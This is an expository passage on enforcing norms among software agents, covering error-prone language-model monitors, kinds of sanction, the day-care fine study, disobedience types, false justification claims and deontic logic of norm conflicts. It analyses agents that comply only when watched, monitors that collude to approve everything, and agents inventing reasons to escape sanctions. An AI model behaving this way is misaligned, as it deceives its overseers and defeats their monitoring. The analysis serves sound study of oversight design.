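A language model could monitor norms that can't be checked by counting, such as a ban on misleading a trading partner, because it can read the agents' messages. Like any classifier, it can miss violations and accuse agents that complied. Both errors affect deterrence differently than a shortage of inspections does.

Suppose an inspection detects an overdraw with probability 0.8 and wrongly reports one with probability 0.1 when the agent has complied. Overdrawing earns the agent 4 − 8p, while complying earns −p, since compliant agents are sometimes fined too. These payoffs are equal when p is 4/7, or about 0.57, so the monitor must inspect more often than before to deter overdraws. With a fine of 10, the detection rate has to exceed the false-alarm rate by at least 0.4. If the gap is smaller, even constant inspection fails, because complying reduces the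 agent's expected fine by too little.

False accusations become the larger problem when violations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 inspected rounds contain an overdraw, this monitor catches 16 of them but also accuses 98 compliant agents, so about 86% of its accusations are false. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because the monitor is right in 898 of the 1,000 rounds, while one that never accused anybody would be right in 980. A useful evaluation of a language model as a monitor has to report its miss rate, its false-alarm rate, and how common violations are.

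The designer can send each accusation to a second monitor before anyone pays a fine. If the second monitor had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would confirm about 13 correct accusations and 10 false ones, and the overall detection rate would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. Two copies of one language model would probably share many mistakes, so the second check would remove fewer false accusations.

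### Kinds of sanction

A fine is one of many possible responses to a violation. Nardin and colleagues define sanctions more broadly than this section has so far, as reactions to either violation or compliance that are meant mainly to promote compliance. They classify sanctions along six dimensions. The table applies their scheme to examples from the computing pool.

| Dimension | Possible values | Examples |
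|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance or enablement | A fine, a bonus, a one-round suspension, advice on estimating the size of a job, or longer hours of access |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | The pool cuts an allowance under its rules, or other agents refuse to trade with the violator |
| Locus | Self-directed or other-directed | An agent lowers its own trust in the violator, or demands compensation from it |
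| Mode | Direct or indirect | A fine, or a bad report that leads others to avoid the violator |
| Polarity | Positive or negative | Praise or a penalty |
| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable | A fine, or a quiet loss of trust |

A sanction's locus is whoever receives and processes it, not whoever it is about, so an agent's loss of trust in another agent counts as a self-directed sanction.

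Sanctions with different purposes change the game in different ways. Punishments and rewards change the payoffs, as in perfect enforcement. Incapacitation removes moves for a limited time, which makes it a temporary form of regimentation. Guidance helps an agent that broke a norm through ignorance or incompetence, which a fine would do little to correct. An unnoticeable sanction protects the agent that applies it from retaliation, but it's a weak deterrent because the violator may never connect the loss with the violation.

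Fornara and Colombetti also distinguish what the violator must do from what others may do in response. In their example of a Dutch auction, the auctioneer must lower the price within a set time if nobody has accepted the last one. If the auctioneer fails, it must pay a fine by a deadline to extinguish its violation. The system also gains the authority to announce the lower price and to reduce the auctioneer's public reputation. The announcement repairs the damage, whereas the fine alone would leave the bidders waiting.

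Nardin and colleagues want enforcers to be able to choose among several sanctions, or waive them, based on the violator's history and the cause of the failure. This flexibility makes enforcement less predictable for an agent deciding whether to comply. Grossi and colleagues warn that too severe a sanction may leave nothing to deter an agent from further violations once it has committed one.

### When a fine becomes a price

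The models discussed so far assume that a fine makes a violation less attractive and changes nothing else. Gneezy and Rustichini tested this assumption in *A Fine is a Price* (2000), studying parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract did not specify a penalty.

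The study ran for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded the number of late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six randomly selected centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four centres were the control group. The six centres added the fine to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels, and the money went to the owner, not the teacher. At the start of week 17, they withdrew the fine without explanation.

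The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from Gneezy and Rustichini's figures for each centre.

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled under the fine and did not fall when it ended. They averaged 6.5 in the first week of the fine, slightly below the earlier level, then climbed over the following weeks. All six centres had more late arrivals under the fine than before it, so one unusual centre does not explain the higher average.

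The low fine can't explain this. Parents knew that the centre would notice a late arrival, so the inspection game's problem of detection did not arise. A small fine might have been too weak to deter them, but it should not by itself have made lateness more attractive, so something else that had kept parents punctual must have weakened.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. Before that, a parent who was often late had to worry about an unspecified response, perhaps even the exclusion of the child. Once the centre announced a fine, parents had reason to believe it was the worst that could happen. Parents tested this belief gradually, which fits the slow increase in lateness, and they did not forget what they had learned when the centre withdrew the fine.

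The title suggests another explanation, that parents came to see lateness as a service they could buy instead of an imposition on the teacher. The price was reasonable, since a baby-sitter earned between 15 and 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. Both explanations fit the totals and may be partly right.

Gneezy and Rustichini's study is good evidence that adding a sanction can increase the behaviour it penalises. However, it covers one minor offence, lateness, in one city, with only four weeks of observation after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they accept that a very large one would probably have stopped lateness.

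The two explanations have different implications for software. An agent that only maximises its payoff already treats every fine as a price, so it has no sense of obligation for the fine to displace. The information effect could still occur, because an agent that does not know how the computing pool treats overdraws may be cautious until it reads a complete list of penalties and finds that the worst is a small fine. A designer could reduce this risk by including suspension for repeated violations in the list.

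A sanction may work better when it also signals that a norm exists and deserves respect. Nardin and colleagues describe work by Andrighetto and Villatoro in which this combination promoted compliance more effectively than a penalty alone. The day-care centres did the opposite, in effect, by adding the lateness charge to the monthly bill along with the fee for care.

### Where can the chain of enforcers stop?

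The monitor's duty to report is itself a norm, so somebody has to implement that as well. Grossi and colleagues express the regress as

Implement(X) = Enforce(X \ Regiment(X)).

Here X is a set of norms, and Regiment(X) contains those that the system regiments or enforces automatically. The operation Enforce takes the remaining norms and adds further norms on how to enforce them. These also need implementing, so the designer has to apply the whole operation again. Grossi and colleagues conclude that this never ends unless the system regiments or automatically enforces every norm at some final level.

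*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives a small program with two levels. Alice has three seconds to achieve a goal. If she fails and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine, and Bob has two seconds to apply it. If Bob fails, the program creates a sanction that removes him from the system. No norm obliges anyone to remove him, so either the software does it automatically or the sanction has no effect.

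Fornara and Colombetti let the designer decide where to stop the regress, even if some violations then go unpunished. For violations that must be punished, they make the system itself the enforcer. They represent it as a special agent that follows its specification without discretion, so it needs no further motive. This ends the regress among the agents, but punishment is guaranteed only if the software works, and only for sanctions the system controls, such as lowering a reputation score or expelling an agent.

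Regimenting the top level can also make the level below it redundant. If the pool's software could detect every missed report, it could report the overdraws itself and the pool would not need a monitor. A monitor is useful when the software can repeat only a small sample of the monitor's checks. Suppose the monitor saves 1 by skipping a check and automatically loses 20 if an audit reveals this. Auditing slightly more than 5% of the checks then makes skipping unprofitable. A small amount of automatic auditing can thus support much more discretionary monitoring, provided the monitor cannot predict which checks the software will repeat.

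The regress can also end with enforcers monitoring each other. Grossi and colleagues cite an argument by Boella and van der Torre that this works if the enforcers do not cooperate. Two monitors could each review the other's reports, so that neither needs a superior. However, non-cooperation is hard to ensure, because each monitor saves effort if both agree to approve everything, and monitors that meet in every round have many chances to reach such an agreement. Rotating the pairs at random would make collusion harder, but it would not help much if all the monitors ran the same program and could predict one another's behaviour.

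Rewards give enforcers a motive, but someone must still hand them out. They work best when issued automatically, which again makes enforcement depend ultimately on regimented software. They also create a motive to invent violations, especially where a monitor's finding makes a violation official, as in the model of delegated power. Nardin and colleagues report a milder version of this problem in reputation systems, where rational agents have no built-in reason to share reliable information about others. Rewarding those who share it improves reporting, but such systems still need ways to discount dishonest reports.

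The remaining proposal is to have enforcers who follow their norms without outside incentives. Nardin and colleagues call a norm internalised when its maintenance no longer depends on external support such as sanctions, and Yan and colleagues include self-enforcement among the traditional approaches. Dastani and colleagues cite Berger and Hevenstone's field study of littering, which found that people in three cultural contexts enforced the norm even when doing so left them worse off. Internalised norms can end the regress, because an enforcer who has internalised the duty to enforce needs no further enforcer. The day-care study suggests that a designer should be careful about adding payments and fines to such motives.

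The designer of an open system cannot look inside other owners' agents, and so cannot tell an agent that has internalised a norm from one that complies only while somebody is watching. The designer can build the monitors in-house and leave the ordinary roles to outside agents. The other participants then have to trust whoever built the monitors, so enforcement ultimately depends on a person or an organisation outside the system.

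## How should an institution treat deliberate violations?

The right response to a violation may depend on why the agent broke the norm. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture that records every violation and then chooses a response based on the agent's reasons. They call the intentional violation of a norm disobedience, and they define an institution as the agents or software that monitor, enforce and maintain the norms.

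### Four types of disobedience

In direct disobedience, the agent hopes to escape the sanction or thinks the gain outweighs it. For example, a driverless taxi might speed on an empty road to arrive sooner.

An exception is a violation that the agent can justify. For example, a taxi might speed because its passenger has a medical emergency, or a robot guide dog might disobey a command to cross because a car is running a red light.

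People who practice civil disobedience break a norm openly in order to change it. For example, on a social media platform that bans explicit content, activists openly post images of female nipples to promote breastfeeding and self-examination for cancer, and accept that the platform will ban them. A troll also breaks the norm openly but offers no argument. An example is a driverless car that always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants everyone to know he can afford the fines.

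| Type | Attitude to being seen | What the agent offers | Attitude to the sanction | Response of the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Hides | No justification | Wants to avoid it | Sanction, and an audit that may improve monitoring |
| Exception | Indifferent | A justification | Expects none | Sanction waived or reduced |
| Civil | Wants publicity | An explanation of why the norm should change | Accepts it | Sanction, and a record for those who review the norms |
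| Troll | Wants publicity | Nothing | Wants it | Sanction, and exclusion from the reform process |

An agent that violates a norm unintentionally, because it didn't know the norm or couldn't comply, can offer an excuse. The institution then usually responds more mildly than it would to a deliberate violation and tries to make the norm clearer.

### What counts as a breach, and what follows from it

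The architecture separates a normative system N from an enforcement policy P. N determines which norms apply to an event, which norm prevails in a conflict, and whether the event is a breach. P determines the sanction for each type of case and which arguments the institution accepts for waiving or reducing it. This separation lets an institution forgive a breach without changing the norm or denying that a breach occurred.

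One could read N as the substantive norms and P as the procedural ones, though Slavkovik and colleagues do not describe them this way. This reading fits P fairly well in the institutional sense of "procedural", because P binds the institution and helps make N effective. It fits N less well, because N includes conflict resolution. A rule that the more specific of two norms prevails governs how an official applies other norms, whatever they require, so it is closer to procedure. The algorithm's most clearly procedural norms are in neither N nor P, which are only its inputs. Those norms set the order of its steps, such as checking a justification before classifying the case.

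*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (Dan-Cohen, 1984) draws a similar distinction in law between conduct rules, which guide the public, and decision rules, which guide officials in applying the conduct rules. Dan-Cohen imagined a world of "acoustic separation", where the public knows only the conduct rules and officials know only the decision rules. There, officials could waive fines in emergencies without tempting anyone to fake an emergency. A designer could imitate this by keeping P secret, but agents would then struggle to argue that they qualify for a waiver, because they wouldn't know its conditions.

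### One event through the pipeline

Suppose a camera records a taxi driving at 80 km/h where the limit is 50. The institution opens a case e, which lists the actor, the act, the time, the context and the evidence, with room for the taxi's account and any argument it offers. From the relevant context C, the monitor computes

I = Detach(N, C) and B = Breach(e, I).

I is the set of obligations and prohibitions that now apply, and B is the subset that the taxi has violated. Here both contain the speed limit. If B were empty, the institution would classify the taxi as obedient and close the case.

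The photograph does not show the reason for the taxi's speed, so the case goes to triage, which fills gaps and resolves inconsistencies in the record. Suppose triage adds the taxi's account that it was taking a passenger with chest pains to a hospital. If this changes the context, the monitor recomputes I and B.

Next, the institution checks the claimed justification. At a minimum, the claim must be relevant to the breach, consistent with the taxi's account, and not contradicted by reliable evidence. A hospital record showing that the passenger arrived at the right time would support the claim. If the claim passes and P permits a waiver for this kind of breach, the institution records the event as "breached, waived", classifies it as an exception, and cancels or reduces the fine.

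If the claim fails, the institution classifies the breach by testing for each type in order. A validated excuse makes the breach unintentional. It counts as civil disobedience only if the agent acted openly, gave a validated explanation, declared a protest and showed that it accepts the sanction. It counts as trolling only if the agent acted openly, gave no argument, and showed positive signs of provocation and of seeking the sanction. Any other breach is direct disobedience, including one by a taxi that claimed an emergency the institution doesn't believe. Later evidence can change the classification, but the institution must record the change.

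### Is a justified exception a violation at all?

The waiver fits awkwardly with the definition of an exception. According to Slavkovik and colleagues, the taxi expects that the limit did not detach, so it had no obligation to break. The pipeline instead finds that the limit did detach and that the taxi broke it, then waives the violation. Ceci and Bianculli write in *Beyond the Digital Judge* that research on AI and law usually represents legal exceptions differently, as defeating the rule, so an agent covered by an exception hasn't violated anything.

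A designer can get that result by writing the emergency into N, and the monitor would then classify the taxi as obedient. Even if the taxi pays nothing either way, the choice matters because a waiver leaves the breach on record. An operator that ranked taxis by recorded breaches would penalise one that often drove patients to hospital. But the record also shows how often the limit is waived, which may be a good reason to amend it. An exception in N seems better when the facts are easy to establish, as with an ambulance on call, and a waiver when somebody has to weigh a disputed claim.

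Requiring each breach to have exactly one type causes another difficulty. Ceci and Bianculli describe a doctor who helped patients die in a country that made an exception only for acts intended to relieve pain. He argued that the exception covered him, but he also confessed publicly and practically asked to be prosecuted so that a court would declare such acts lawful. Juries acquitted him several times before one convicted him of second-degree murder.

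He was both claiming an exception and protesting, but the pipeline allows only one kind of argument per event. If his argument is tagged as a justification and the institution accepts it, the case becomes an exception with no record of the protest. If the institution rejects it, he can't be classed as civilly disobedient, because that type requires an argument tagged as an explanation. He is then put in the same class as the taxi whose violation was meant to go unnoticed. Tagging the claim to a waiver and the protest separately would solve this.

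### How an agent weighs disobedience

The agent chooses before the institution responds, and can take the likely response into account. Slavkovik and colleagues adapt philosopher Chris Tucker's model, in which the agent compares its options in pairs. The justifying weight JW(a ∥ b) measures how strongly the agent's reasons support choosing a rather than b. The requiring weight RW(a ∥ b) measures how strongly those reasons count against choosing b rather than a.

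Option a is acceptable against b if JW(a ∥ b) ≥ RW(b ∥ a).

Option a is decisive against b if RW(a ∥ b) > JW(b ∥ a).

If a is decisive, b is unacceptable against it. The table gives the weights for an activist choosing between civil disobedience and obeying the platform's ban.

| Reason | Favours | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Civil disobedience | 3 | 2 |
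| Prospect of reform | Civil disobedience | 3 | 2 |
| Taking an open stand | Civil disobedience | 2 | 1 |
| Avoiding the sanction | Obedience | 2 | 2 |
| Preserving general compliance | Obedience | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | Civil disobedience | 8 | 5 |
| **Total** | Obedience | 4 | 3 |

Civil disobedience is acceptable because its justifying weight of 8 is at least as large as the requiring weight of 3 for obedience. It is also decisive because its requiring weight of 5 exceeds the justifying weight of 4 for obedience. It also beats posting the images covertly, by 6 to 4 and 4 to 3. The activist therefore protests openly.

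Each of the two decisive margins is only one unit. If avoiding the sanction had a justifying weight of 3 instead of 2, the total for obeying would be 5, and obeying would also be acceptable. The model would then use a third quantity, the commending weight, to choose between the acceptable options. Slavkovik and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the method and don't explain how an agent should obtain them, so the example can't show that an activist ought to protest.

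### Claims that cost nothing to make

The pipeline relies heavily on the reasons agents declare, which gives them an incentive to invent reasons. A taxi that speeds without an excuse or justification commits direct disobedience. If it falsely claims an emergency, it escapes the fine when the institution accepts the claim, and otherwise is treated as if it had made no claim. Lying therefore can't leave the taxi worse off unless P adds a penalty for false claims.

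Suppose the fine is 100 and the institution accepts 30% of false claims. A taxi caught speeding then expects to pay 70 if it lies and 100 if it does not. With an extra penalty s for a rejected claim, lying costs more than not lying when 0.7s > 30, so s has to be at least 43. This would not deter many honest taxis from making claims. If the institution accepted 90% of genuine claims, a taxi with a real emergency would expect to pay about 14 by claiming it. The calculation depends on the institution's error rates, which, like any monitor's, are hard to know in advance.

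An agent can mislead the institution without lying outright. Ceci and Bianculli argue that people often choose what to do and then adopt an interpretation of the law that permits it. An agent that did the same could offer a coherent argument that played no part in its decision, and the minimum checks would not expose this. A company could also manipulate protest records by having a thousand of its agents protest against the same fee.

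Slavkovik and colleagues left whistleblowing out of this architecture because it specifically concerns privacy. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats it separately, with stricter screening. An agent that reports wrongdoing by its producer gets protection only if it had privileged access to the information, used an authorised channel and made a coherent claim that reliable evidence does not contradict. It normally has to report to internal compliance first, but in urgent cases it can report directly to an independent auditor or a regulator. The institution replaces the agent's name with a pseudonym before investigating. Restricting the channel limits the harm from a false report. The disobedience pipeline cannot limit the harm from speeding in this way, because the taxi has already endangered others by the time it offers a reason.

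### Contesting a ruling

The disobedience paper reports no experiment. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would have revealed no more weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. That is plausible for the four types, but even a small simulation could have tested whether agents learn to make false claims. The paper also assumes a single normative system, whereas a real taxi is subject to both traffic law and its operator's rules, which may conflict.

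The pipeline's designers acknowledge that it implicitly treats the institution as infallible. They note that in practice agents have the right to contest decisions about detachment and sanctions, and they call for future work to add this right to the architecture. The existing design stores the norms applied, the breaches found and the reasons for amendments, and it allows a recorded change of type. Future work could build on these features, but no step currently lets the agent start a review.

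The taxi could contest the ruling by denying that the limit applied on that road, which is a dispute about N. Or it could accept the breach but object that the institution wrongly rejected the hospital record, or that the fine was too high under P. A useful appeal procedure would identify which finding the taxi disputes and give the case to somebody who did not make that finding. It would also need a time limit, since an agent that can appeal indefinitely can postpone every sanction.

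### When is a violation justified?

The older argument for justified violation starts from the values that norms serve. A ban on vehicles in a park protects the people there, so keeping out an ambulance called for one of them would defeat the ban's purpose. No designer can list every such case beforehand. Advocates of value-based reasoning therefore want agents to compare the values that each action promotes or harms, and to resolve conflicting arguments with a ranking of values.

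The taxi's speed limit protects safety, and on an empty road, getting the passenger to hospital quickly also serves safety. On a busy road, the passenger's safety conflicts with other people's, and agents that rank the two differently may reach different conclusions without making a logical error. An institution that accepts such arguments must therefore decide which rankings it will recognise, or P will excuse any agent that ranks its own interests first.

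In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Singh look for limits in court decisions. They list four kinds of reason for breaking a norm: the interests of the person the agent serves, that person's values, the public interest, and protest. They also adapt three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For the taxi, the objective test is whether the passenger was really ill, the subjective test is whether the taxi believed it, and the practical test is whether speeding was sensible in that traffic. If the passenger faked chest pains, the taxi could pass the subjective test but fail the objective one.

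In one case Singh and Singh discuss, *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock. Singh and Singh also note that the authorities may overlook speeding to a hospital if nobody is hurt, but probably not if somebody is. P could include the same condition. More generally, they argue that the legitimacy of a violation should determine the sanction, so an agent shouldn't conclude that an act is legitimate just because nobody punishes it.

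### The case for strictness

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should be designed to obey human laws. Agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts will also be able to do things that would be illegal for a person, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that lawless agents could severely threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. The scale of software strengthens their argument, because a driver who misjudges an emergency endangers people on one journey, while a fleet running the same program may repeat the error on thousands.

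Strict obedience to the law allows some flexibility because the law has its own exceptions, as *Ploof* shows. The main disagreement is about cases where no exception clearly applies. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, suggest a way to handle some of these. In one of their examples, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn on the way to a hospital, and the passenger overrides the refusal. They would let a user override a refusal to break the law if the user understands that the act breaks a norm and accepts liability, but not if the refusal protects other people, since bystanders have not consented to the risk.

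This seems the best default for most software, because it leaves the judgment to someone a court can hold responsible. It would not work for the guide dog, whose owner cannot see the car and has no time to discuss it. Institutions would also still need to classify violations, because people would still break norms deliberately, as would agents whose owners chose a different default.

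## What happens when norms conflict?

Sometimes an agent breaks a norm because it cannot satisfy every norm that applies. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a 2017 survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, defines a norm conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. That definition is slightly too narrow, because three norms can be impossible to satisfy together even when any two of them are compatible.

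The computing pool could face three kinds of conflict. First, two substantive norms can conflict. The cap might limit an agent to 10 units while its contract with a hospital obliges it to run a job that needs 14. Second, a procedure can block the result the substantive norms require, as the missing stamp did for the driver of the clean car. Third, two procedures can produce different results for the same decision. The ten agents might vote to raise the cap to 12 while the owner of the hardware, following its own rules, lowers it to 8.

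If two substantive norms conflict, a designer can rank them by importance. Ranking works less well when a substantive norm conflicts with a procedural one. If the right result always took priority over the procedure, any agent that felt sure it was right could skip the procedure. If two procedural norms conflict, a ranking doesn't help until somebody has the authority to set it.

### An emergency in the computing pool

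Suppose the pool adopts three new rules:

- E: In an emergency, the affected agent must take 14 units within the round.
- A: No agent may exceed the cap without approval.
- T: The approver must keep every request open for two rounds before granting it.

Any two of these rules can be satisfied together. The agent can satisfy E and A if the approver grants the request at once, E and T if it takes the units without approval, and A and T if it waits. But in an emergency, the agent cannot satisfy all three.

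Here the procedure set by A and T blocks the result that E requires. T binds the approver rather than the agent, so the agent can't make the approver hurry. Acting alone, the agent can only neglect the emergency or break the approval rule.

### Detecting a conflict

A program that compared these rules two at a time would find no conflict. Santos and colleagues report that every detection method they surveyed compares only two norms. Checking larger groups soon requires far more computation. Thirty norms form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, but more than a billion groups of all sizes.

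Direct conflicts, such as an obligation to do p and a prohibition of p for the same agent, are the easiest to find. Indirect conflicts depend on facts about the domain. If doing q involves doing p, an obligation to do q conflicts with a prohibition of p, but a program can detect this only if it has information about how q and p are related. OnCheckIn, one of the surveyed programs, uses a map of such relations. It passes a norm that applies to a university down to an institute, then to the professors there, and then to a professor named John, and compares the norms that reach him.

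A permission and a prohibition conflict less severely. If one norm permits an agent to open a file and another prohibits it, the agent can leave the file closed without violating either.

An agent can sometimes satisfy two norms that appear to conflict. Santos and colleagues describe a method that looks for overlapping ranges of values. In its example, one norm obliges an agent to place a sensor where x is between 10 and 50 and y is between 5 and 45, and another forbids placing it where x is between 5 and 60 and y is between 15 and 40. The two areas overlap where x is between 10 and 50 and y is between 15 and 40. If the obligation lets the agent choose any position in its area, the agent can satisfy both norms by placing the sensor at y = 10. The norms conflict only if the agent must cover the whole area or has no position available outside the overlap.

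Other norms clash only if events happen in a certain order. Suppose an agent must delete a job's data within one round of finishing the job, but must keep all its data from when the monitor reports the agent until the case closes. The agent breaks neither norm if the report arrives after the deletion, but has to break one if it arrives just before. *Detection of Runtime Normative Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems based on Execution Scenarios* describes how to detect such conflicts by testing norms against possible sequences of events. *Strategies for Resolving Normative Conflict That Depends on Execution Order* (Belchior, dos Santos and da Silva, 2018) covers how to resolve them.

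### Rank, recency and specificity

Designers of multi-agent systems have borrowed three criteria from law for deciding which norm takes priority: the one from the higher authority (*lex superior*), the later one (*lex posterior*), or the more specific one (*lex specialis*). Each criterion is reasonable, but they can favor different norms. Suppose the pool's backup agent wants 14 units and finds three norms in the rule book.

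| Norm | Issued by | Date | Criterion that favours it | Limit for the backup agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent may take more than 10 units | Owner of the hardware | January | Rank | 10 |
| The backup agent may take 14 units | Vote of the members | March | Specificity | 14 |
| Every agent may take up to 12 units and no more | Vote of the members | June | Recency | 12 |

The designer can settle this by ordering the criteria, for instance rank first, then specificity, then recency. That order gives a limit of 10. It would not settle every conflict, because two equally specific norms can be adopted in the same vote.

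In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) call specificity a "red herring". They argue that a prohibition of a general act extends to its specific forms, but an obligation does not. A prohibition of cooking prohibits cooking vegetables, while an obligation to cook can be met by cooking rice. "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" are therefore compatible. The specific norm seems to override the general one only because the general one never required cooking vegetables.

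In their account, the later norm takes precedence in a real conflict. If someone says "You cannot cook vegetables" and later "You must help cook vegetables", the later statement makes an exception for helping. In the reverse order, the later general ban cancels the earlier specific duty, although the specificity criterion would have preserved it. A program that follows this account must represent when each norm appeared and which acts it covers. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) gives every norm a time stamp and formally defines when one norm's acts include another's.

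Olson and colleagues are right that many supposed conflicts disappear on inspection, but "red herring" is too strong. "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" do conflict if the kitchen contains only vegetables. Their account also models a single speaker who changes her mind, so it fits a rule book with many contributors less well. Lawyers often presume that a later general law leaves an earlier specific one intact, because the legislators may not have had the specific case in mind. The members who voted in June may have forgotten about the backup agent.

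### Constrained output

The priority criteria compare norms in pairs, so they do not directly resolve the emergency. Constrained output, which Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2001, works on whole sets of norms. It sets aside just enough norms to make the remaining ones consistent. Boella and van der Torre use a version with preferences in their 2008 article on substantive and procedural norms, and illustrate it with three rules:

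- a: always m, written (⊤, m)
- b: if p then n, written (p, n)
- c: if o then not m, written (o, ¬m).

They rank the set {b, c} above the set {a, b}. Suppose that o is the only fact.

1. Apply all the rules. Rule a yields m and rule c yields ¬m, which is a contradiction. Rule b yields nothing because p does not hold.
2. Find the *maxfamily*, which contains every set of rules that yields a consistent output and would stop doing so if it gained another rule. The set {a, c} fails because it yields the contradiction. The sets {a, b} and {b, c} pass. Rule a alone is also consistent, but it is not maximal because it fits inside {a, b}. The maxfamily is therefore {a, b} and {b, c}.
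3. Find the *preffamily*, which keeps only the most preferred members of the maxfamily. Here that is {b, c}.
4. Calculate the output of what remains. The set {b, c} yields ¬m, so the agent must bring about "not m".

Rule b remains, although it has no effect here. If p also held, the output would contain n too, so a conflict over m does not affect an unrelated obligation.

Without the preference, both sets would survive step 3. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) describes two ways to continue. Skeptical output contains only what all the surviving sets yield, which leaves m undecided. Credulous output contains everything that at least one of them yields, which here includes both m and ¬m. An agent can't act on both, but the credulous output does show which obligations have some support.

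For the emergency, E becomes (emergency, take), A becomes (⊤, ¬take ∨ approved), and T becomes (⊤, ¬approved), where "approved" means approval within the current round. The maxfamily contains three sets.

| Rules kept | Rule set aside | Resulting obligations |
|---|---|---|
| E and A | T | Take the units, with immediate approval |
| E and T | A | Take the units without approval |
| A and T | E | Do not take the units |

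The method finds the conflict that a pairwise comparison would miss and lists every way to resolve it by dropping a single rule, but it does not choose among them. If the pool ranks E and A together above the other sets, it obliges the approver to act at once.

If the approver is offline, immediate approval is impossible, so the designer can add ¬approved to the facts. The method also requires the output to be consistent with the facts, which rules out the first row and leaves the pool to choose between the other two. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) traces this requirement to a 1969 paper by Bengt Hansson, who treated the facts as settled. Nobody can undo what has already happened, so no obligation should require it.

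A better solution would be to change the rules before an emergency occurs. For example, rule A could let an agent take the units first and seek approval within two rounds, as long as it returns the same amount from later allowances if the approver refuses. All three rules would then be compatible. Alternatively, the pool could keep the rules and waive the violation, but then an agent would not know beforehand whether it may act.

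### Contrary-to-duty obligations

The monitor's duty to report an overdraw applies only after somebody has broken the cap. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it specifies what to do when someone has violated another duty. Norms on sanctions usually have this form too, so a logic must be able to represent contrary-to-duty obligations to represent most enforcement.

The standard test is a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, state it as follows:

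1. A certain man ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The sensible conclusion is that he ought not to tell them. But a direct translation into ordinary deontic logic, with its single operator O, gives O go, O(go → tell), ¬go → O ¬tell, and ¬go. The first two formulas imply O tell, and the last two imply O ¬tell. The logic does not allow conflicting obligations, so the formulas contradict each other.

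Moving the obligation operator avoids the inconsistency but makes a norm redundant when it plainly isn't. If the third sentence becomes O(¬go → ¬tell), it follows from O go. If the second becomes go → O tell, it follows from the fact that he doesn't go.

Pigozzi and van der Torre also give a two-agent version, in which agent j must punish agent i if i disobeys and must not punish i otherwise. If i disobeys, the same reasoning can imply that j both must and must not punish i. They note that the paradox disappears, "in a way", once a designer specifies the time of each duty or which agent owes it. However, another version has no sequence of events and no agents. There ought to be no dog, there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog and no sign if there isn't, and there is a dog.

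Constrained output handles Chisholm's puzzle better. Steen writes the norms as (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), where h is helping and t is telling, and adds the fact ¬h. Without constraints, an operation that feeds results back in as inputs yields h, t and ¬t. Using the facts as constraints removes the norm (⊤, h), because its result contradicts ¬h. The other two norms remain and yield ¬t, which is the intended result.

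With this answer, the duty to help no longer appears in the output, although, as Steen notes, it is in principle still in force. A program that read only the output could not detect that the man had done anything wrong, or distinguish breaches from exceptions. Suppose dogs are banned except at houses by the sea. If a house has a dog, the ban is missing from the output whether or not the house is by the sea. The designer therefore has to record breaches separately, before the method removes the norms that the facts contradict.

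Deciding which facts are settled is harder still. If the man has only decided to stay at home, he can still change his mind, and he should both go and tell his neighbours. If a program treated his decision as settled, he could escape the duty to go by announcing that he would not go. His duty not to tell them begins only when it is too late to go, and the four sentences do not specify when that is.

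### The order puzzle

Boella and van der Torre's example takes a ranking of sets as given, but designers more often know how individual norms rank. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, show how much depends on the step from one ranking to the other. They use a known example in which a corporal receives orders from three officers:

- The Captain (rank 1) orders that in winter the heating should be on.
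- The Major (rank 2) orders that in winter the window should be closed.
- The Colonel (rank 3) orders that whenever the heating is on, the window should be open.

Suppose it is winter (w) and an agent has three orders: if it is winter, the heating should be on (w, h); if it is winter, the window should not be open (w, ¬o); and if the heating is on, the window should be open (h, o). As in the emergency, the agent can follow any two of these orders but not all three. Liao and colleagues compare three procedures from earlier work.

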